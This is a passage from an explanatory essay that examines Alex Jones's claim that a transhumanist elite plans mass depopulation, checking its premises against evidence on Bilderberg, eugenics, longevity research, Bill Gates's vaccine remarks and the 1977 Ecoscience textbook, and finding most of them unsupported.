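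In this interview, Jones said the globalists plan to reduce the population through "slow starvation", by restricting farming and energy. In 2016 he had told the Texas Tribune that they would release plagues. He now called the starvation plan official policy, but neither the United Nations nor the World Economic Forum has published a plan to starve people.

Jones also changed his account of where the survivors would live. In *Endgame* they lived in compact, prison-like cities. In 2025 he said the globalists would have compact city-states, "like the Hunger Games", with medicine and advanced technology, while everybody else worked the land "with a much reduced world population". But a couple of minutes later he warned that people would need permission to leave their "15 minute city", a planning term for a neighbourhood with shops and services close by. The elite keeps the advanced technology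 in both versions, but Jones is inconsistent about where everyone else will live.

The people Jones accuses change more predictably. Schwab left the World Economic Forum in 2025, and Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, became one of its interim co-chairs. Jones told Carlson's audience to research Fink and predicted that he would become even more unpopular than Schwab. Breddels had found a similar pattern in earlier material, where Jones added new enemies while his ideology stayed fairly consistent.

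Jones also turned against Trump, a former ally. He had told Carlson that Trump was "95%" opposed to the globalist plan, but he said Trump mistook it for stupidity and didn't see that it was deliberate. Six months later, Trump attacked Jones, Carlson and other former supporters in a long post on Truth Social. Media Matters' *Alex Jones responds to Trump's attack on him* (2026), a clip from Jones's show of 9 April 2026, shows him promising to stand against "this new Trump who by the day becomes more demonic" and saying that Trump still had time to turn back.

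## Does the argument hold?

Jones rarely lays out his case in order, but it depends on five premises:

1. A small, coordinated elite directs world affairs.
2. This elite has inherited the aims of the eugenics movement.
3. Technology will give very long life and great power to whoever has it.
4. The elite will keep the technology for itself.
5. It therefore means to kill or enslave everybody else.

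Several of these claims contain some truth. But Jones's argument needs all five to be true, and the last doesn't follow from the others, since people can hoard a medicine without killing those who go without it.

### Who directs whom

Bilderberg is one of Jones's better examples of an elite at work. According to the culture magazine Flaunt, about 130 people attend the three-day conference, including prime ministers, spy chiefs and bank bosses. Peter Thiel, an investor who has given money to anti-ageing research, has sat on its 35-member steering committee. So at least one person who has helped run Bilderberg hopes to defeat ageing.

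Thiel's seat gives him influence, but Jones has to show that people like him give governments their orders. Media Matters' *Alex Jones Is Using Sheen-Related Media Blitz To Promote His Conspiracy Theories* (2011) reports that Jones's website once offered an example, claiming that Bilderberg "luminaries" had chosen Barack Obama over Hillary Clinton at their 2008 meeting. But by the time that meeting opened on 5 June, Obama had already had enough delegates to win the Democratic nomination for two days.

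Transhumanists don't act as one group. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, describes a split between libertarians, who stress each person's right to upgrade, and a left-leaning wing that wants the benefits to reach everyone. He also notes that Ray Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, two of the most influential figures, reject the label "transhumanist".

### Julian Huxley's two causes

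Jones has much better evidence for the link between transhumanism and eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", became president of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1959. He had also been the first head of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science. In a 1946 pamphlet about UNESCO's purpose, he conceded that a radical eugenic policy would be politically impossible for many years, but he wanted the agency to inform the public about the subject so that "much that now is unthinkable may at least become thinkable".

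It doesn't follow that later transhumanists are carrying out Huxley's wishes. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression. Medical researchers use both, but that isn't evidence that they want to breed better humans. To show a shared plan, Jones would need evidence that today's transhumanists want to control who has children, as the eugenicists did.

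Most transhumanists say they want the reverse of what Jones claims. Thomas describes their principle of "morphological freedom", each person's right to modify their body or refuse to. Living forever is also an odd goal for a eugenicist, because eugenics changes who is born, whereas life extension keeps existing people alive.

Thomas mentions the transhumanist movement's links to Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, who had told scientists that he hoped to seed the human race with his own DNA. Epstein is about as close as anyone has come to the villain Jones describes, but he wanted to father many children, and his plan didn't require the death of 80 percent of humanity.

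### What the money has bought

Rich people do pay for research into extending life. San Jose Inside's *Brotopia* describes the funders of the mid-2010s, including Larry Ellison, founder of the software company Oracle, who said that "death makes me very angry". Ellison and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson invested in Human Longevity, which aimed to collect a million human genomes by 2020 but fell far short.

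The sums have grown since then. Altos Labs, which tries to rejuvenate cells, started in 2022 with $3 billion. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put $180 million into a similar company, Retro Biosciences. Taxpayers also fund America's National Institute on Aging, which has a budget of more than $4 billion a year, though it spends most of that on dementia.

So far the funding has produced better results in mice than in people. In 2009 American laboratories reported that rapamycin, a drug for transplant patients, made mice live about a tenth longer. In January 2026 American regulators cleared the first human trial of a treatment that partly resets old cells to a younger state, in patients with damaged optic nerves. Nobody has shown that any drug slows human ageing as a whole, and the record for the longest human life has stood since 1997.

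Jones sometimes talks as though the elite already has life-extension technology. The deaths of two men his website called "criminal overlords" suggest otherwise. The banker David Rockefeller and the former presidential adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski both died in 2017, at 101 and 89.

Jones's argument is stronger on power. Artificial intelligence has advanced much faster than anti-ageing medicine, and a few companies own the most capable systems. One can worry about that without supposing that the owners are working together, and some are in conflict. Elon Musk, for example, has sued OpenAI, which he helped to found.

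### Will the price fall?

Zoltan Istvan answered the fear of hoarding much as Kurzweil did, by pointing to the falling price of mobile phones. In about 2014, he conceded that the best robotic heart cost $200,000, which he thought only the rich could afford, but he expected artificial hearts to be affordable within 20 years. He also admitted that some implants can be tracked, and promised that transhumanists would push for ones that can't. But phones still track their owners, even though people object to it.

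The 20 years he gave end around 2034. In 2026 artificial hearts are still rare and expensive, and most patients who receive one are waiting for a donor heart. But a high price doesn't necessarily limit a treatment to the rich. American hospitals bill more than a million dollars for a heart transplant, but insurers or the government pay, so most recipients aren't rich.

HIV drugs are a harder case for Istvan than phones. In the late 1990s they cost more than $10,000 a year per patient. Campaigners and Indian manufacturers forced the price down, and generic versions now cost less than $100, but millions of people died before the drugs reached them. In the United States, the richest 1 percent of men already live nearly 15 years longer than the poorest 1 percent.

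So Istvan is too relaxed about unequal access. But Jones makes a much stronger claim, that the elite will deliberately keep the treatments to itself. That would be difficult. Companies would have to test a longevity drug on large numbers of ordinary volunteers for years, and would make far more money by selling it than by hiding it. Rapamycin, one of the most promising candidates, is already a cheap generic.

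### Bill Gates and the vaccines

An elite that hoarded everything would still need a reason to kill. Jones often tries to prove that the elite intends to kill by citing what its supposed members have said. His 2010 attack on Bill Gates is a good test of this approach because Gates's words are on record.

In January of that year Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, pledged $10 billion for vaccines over the next decade. On 1 March Paul Joseph Watson, a British writer for Jones's site Prison Planet, wrote that Gates wanted vaccines that "sterilize people". On his radio show the next day, Jones called Gates "a huge eugenicist" and spoke of a "scientific dictatorship". The Southern Poverty Law Center, quoted by Media Matters, paraphrased Jones as saying that Gates planned to sterilise the population with vaccines, which matches Watson's post.

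Watson was reacting to a talk about carbon dioxide that Gates had given at the TED conference in February. Gates said that total emissions depend on four numbers multiplied together: the number of people, the number of services each person uses, the energy each service takes, and the carbon dioxide each unit of energy produces. In the transcript published by National Geographic Learning, he said that the world had 6.8 billion people and was heading for about nine billion. He said that good work on vaccines, health care and reproductive health could "lower that by, perhaps, 10 or 15 percent", but he still saw "an increase of about 1.3".

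If by "that" Gates meant the nine billion, the population would reach 7.65 to 8.1 billion. If he meant the growth of 2.2 billion, it would reach about 8.7 or 8.8 billion, which fits the rest of his sentence better because it is roughly 1.3 times 6.8 billion. Either way, there would be at least 850 million more people than in 2010. The arithmetic rules out depopulation on anything like Jones's scale, but not sterilisation, which could also slow growth.

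Watson inferred that Gates must mean vaccines that stop people having children, because vaccines that save lives ought to raise the population. This is a fair puzzle, but Gates had already answered it in the Gates Foundation's *Annual Letter 2010*, where he wrote that as health in poor countries improves, "people will choose to have smaller families".

Suppose a couple want at least a 95 percent chance that two of their children will grow up. If one child in five dies, three births give them only a 90 percent chance, so they need four. On average, 3.2 of those four children will survive. If only one child in fifty dies, two births are enough, and about two children survive. The next generation is then smaller, even though fewer children die. Real parents don't calculate like this, but those who expect to lose children tend to have extra ones.

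Bangladesh shows the change on a large scale. In 1970, more than one child in five died before the age of five, and women had nearly seven children on average. Now about one child in thirty dies before that age, and women have about two children. Schooling and contraception also spread during those years, so vaccines don't account for all of the change. The population still more than doubled, because birth rates took decades to follow death rates down.

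*Depopulation by vaccines* (2012), a post on the medical blog Respectful Insolence, accused anti-vaccine writers of wilfully misinterpreting Gates. Watson may have been sincerely puzzled, but the explanation was public before he wrote. Population growth since then also counts against his theory. Sub-Saharan Africa, where Gates has paid for many vaccines, had fewer than 900 million people in 2010 and now has more than 1.2 billion.

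### The textbook

Watson also said that John Holdren, then President Obama's science adviser, had advocated "precisely the same method" in *Ecoscience*, a 1977 textbook he wrote with the biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich. The broadcaster Glenn Beck had made a similar claim in 2009. Farley (2009), in *Glenn Beck claims science czar John Holdren proposed forced abortions*, checked Beck's claim against the book.

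Holdren and the Ehrlichs did discuss putting a sterilising drug in drinking water. They said that no such drug existed, that the idea horrified people, and that the risk of side effects counted against using one. They also thought the US Constitution could permit compulsory abortion if a population crisis became severe enough to endanger society. They called milder methods "a far better choice".

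Farley rated Beck's claim "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact's lowest grade. He was right that the book doesn't propose these measures, but its authors wrote that "some countries may ultimately have to resort to them". The "planetary regime" Watson warned about is also in the book. In the passage that Catholic News Agency (2009) quotes, the authors suggest that such a body might determine "the optimum population for the world and for each region" and would have some power to enforce the agreed limits.

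Jones's listeners have reason to find this alarming. The American Prospect's *Holdren's Controversial Population Control Past* (2009) places the book in a bipartisan panic about overpopulation that led to human-rights abuses. In 1976–77, for example, India sterilised about eight million people, many under threat or by force.

But the book is poor evidence about Gates, who didn't write it and was talking about something else 33 years later. It is also poor evidence of a plan to kill billions, since the measures in it were meant to prevent births. At Holdren's confirmation hearing in 2009, a senator asked him whether determining the optimal population was a proper role of government, and he said no.

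### Rivals or slaves

Since *Endgame* came out in 2007, the world's population has grown from 6.7 billion to about 8.3 billion in 2026. The increase of 1.6 billion is larger than the population Jones expected the elite to leave alive.

Jones could reply that the killing hasn't started, but he has said the attack on fertility is already under way. In June 2010, holding up a juice box, he told his audience that hormone-mimicking chemicals in plastic were part of a "chemical warfare operation" to make people gay so they wouldn't have children. Some chemicals in plastics do mimic oestrogen, and scientists are studying their effects on fertility. Birth rates have fallen in much of the world, but governments haven't welcomed this as a success. China, South Korea and Hungary now pay people to have children.

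The motive that the Texas Tribune reported, less competition for life extension, makes little sense unless treatments are in short supply, as donor organs are. A drug company can make more pills, and the cost of discovering a drug is easier to bear when billions of people share it. Even where supplies are limited, a few thousand very rich people can outbid everyone else without killing anybody.

The massacre would also kill most of the people the elite needs. The world has roughly nine million researchers. If they died at the same 80 percent rate as everyone else, fewer than two million would be left to work on immortality. The elite would lose most of its nurses and factory workers too.

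Enslaving people makes sense only if the elite needs their work, which is a reason to keep them alive. Jones could say that the elite needs only a fifth of them, but he also imagines supercomputers running the survivors' cities. If machines that capable could do the other work too, the elite wouldn't need slaves. If the machines couldn't, killing four workers out of five would leave the elite much poorer.

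### A warning read as a plan

Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose mail bombs killed three people, handled this problem better than Jones does. He wrote that if machines did all the work and a tiny elite controlled them, everyone else would be "a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite might then "exterminate the mass of humanity". A more humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to reduce births until most people died out, and a soft-hearted one might keep people comfortable, like domestic animals.

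Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski's passage in a 1999 book. Joy quoted it again in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), where he called Kaczynski's crimes murderous but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning.

Jones's phrase "future not needing us" suggests that he knew Joy's essay, or at least its title. The passage from Kaczynski also contains much of Jones's theory, including the tiny elite, the unwanted masses, the killing and the control of births, but not a plan. Kaczynski described what an elite might do if machines made everyone else unnecessary, and he opposed it. Jones says that an elite has already decided to do it.

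Joy himself worried more about a loss of control. He thought individuals or small groups would be able to cause mass destruction with engineered organisms or self-copying machines, using knowledge alone, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information. He also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of land and energy until humans couldn't afford to live, an outcome that doesn't require anyone to want people dead.

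Cohen (2025), in *Fear of a transhumanist future*, calls this way of thinking a "speculative present". Cohen studies "millennial" conspiracy believers, meaning people of any age who expect the world to be transformed. They treat possible futures as part of the present, so transhumanism is always a coming danger but also seems to be here already. This describes well how Jones turns Joy's "could" into "will".

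Cohen also finds that many of these believers welcome implants, altered DNA and artificial intelligence when they think the technology comes from extraterrestrials, but see tyranny when humans build it. Jones makes a similar distinction, with God in place of the extraterrestrials. The Week reported that he condemned "an elite playing God" in the same 2016 broadcast where he claimed life extension as God's promise. Cohen's idea explains why the theory feels convincing, but it is no guide to which of the feared futures might happen.

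### Critics who don't need a plot

The philosopher Émile Torres reaches a conclusion that sounds like Jones's. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, Torres argues that many Silicon Valley leaders embrace a future in which digital beings replace biological humans, and calls this preference "human extinctionist". Torres bases this on an ideology that these people discuss openly, not on a secret committee. That many leaders hold this view is still a strong claim, and hoping for digital successors is different from planning to kill people to make room for them.

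Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, objects to the eugenic strain of transhumanism. In Stanford Law School's *The Billionaire Broligarchs Want to Live Forever* (2026), he mocks billionaires who think they are superhuman and want to spread their genes. He also says that editing genes for intelligence is nowhere near possible. In The Skeptic's *Fears of creeping transhumanism give space for overt conspiracism*, Aaron Rabinowitz warns that some anti-transhumanist theories have antisemitic roots. He favours technology that reduces suffering but wants people to develop it ethically.

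Thomas makes the broadest criticism. He thinks that the idea of "enhancement" ranks some people above others, and that transhumanists pay too little attention to the economy in which companies will develop and sell the technology. He argues that transhumanists may sincerely want everyone to benefit, but that advanced capitalism makes this unlikely. If Thomas is right, poor people could lose out without anyone planning it, and removing Klaus Schwab or Larry Fink would make little difference.
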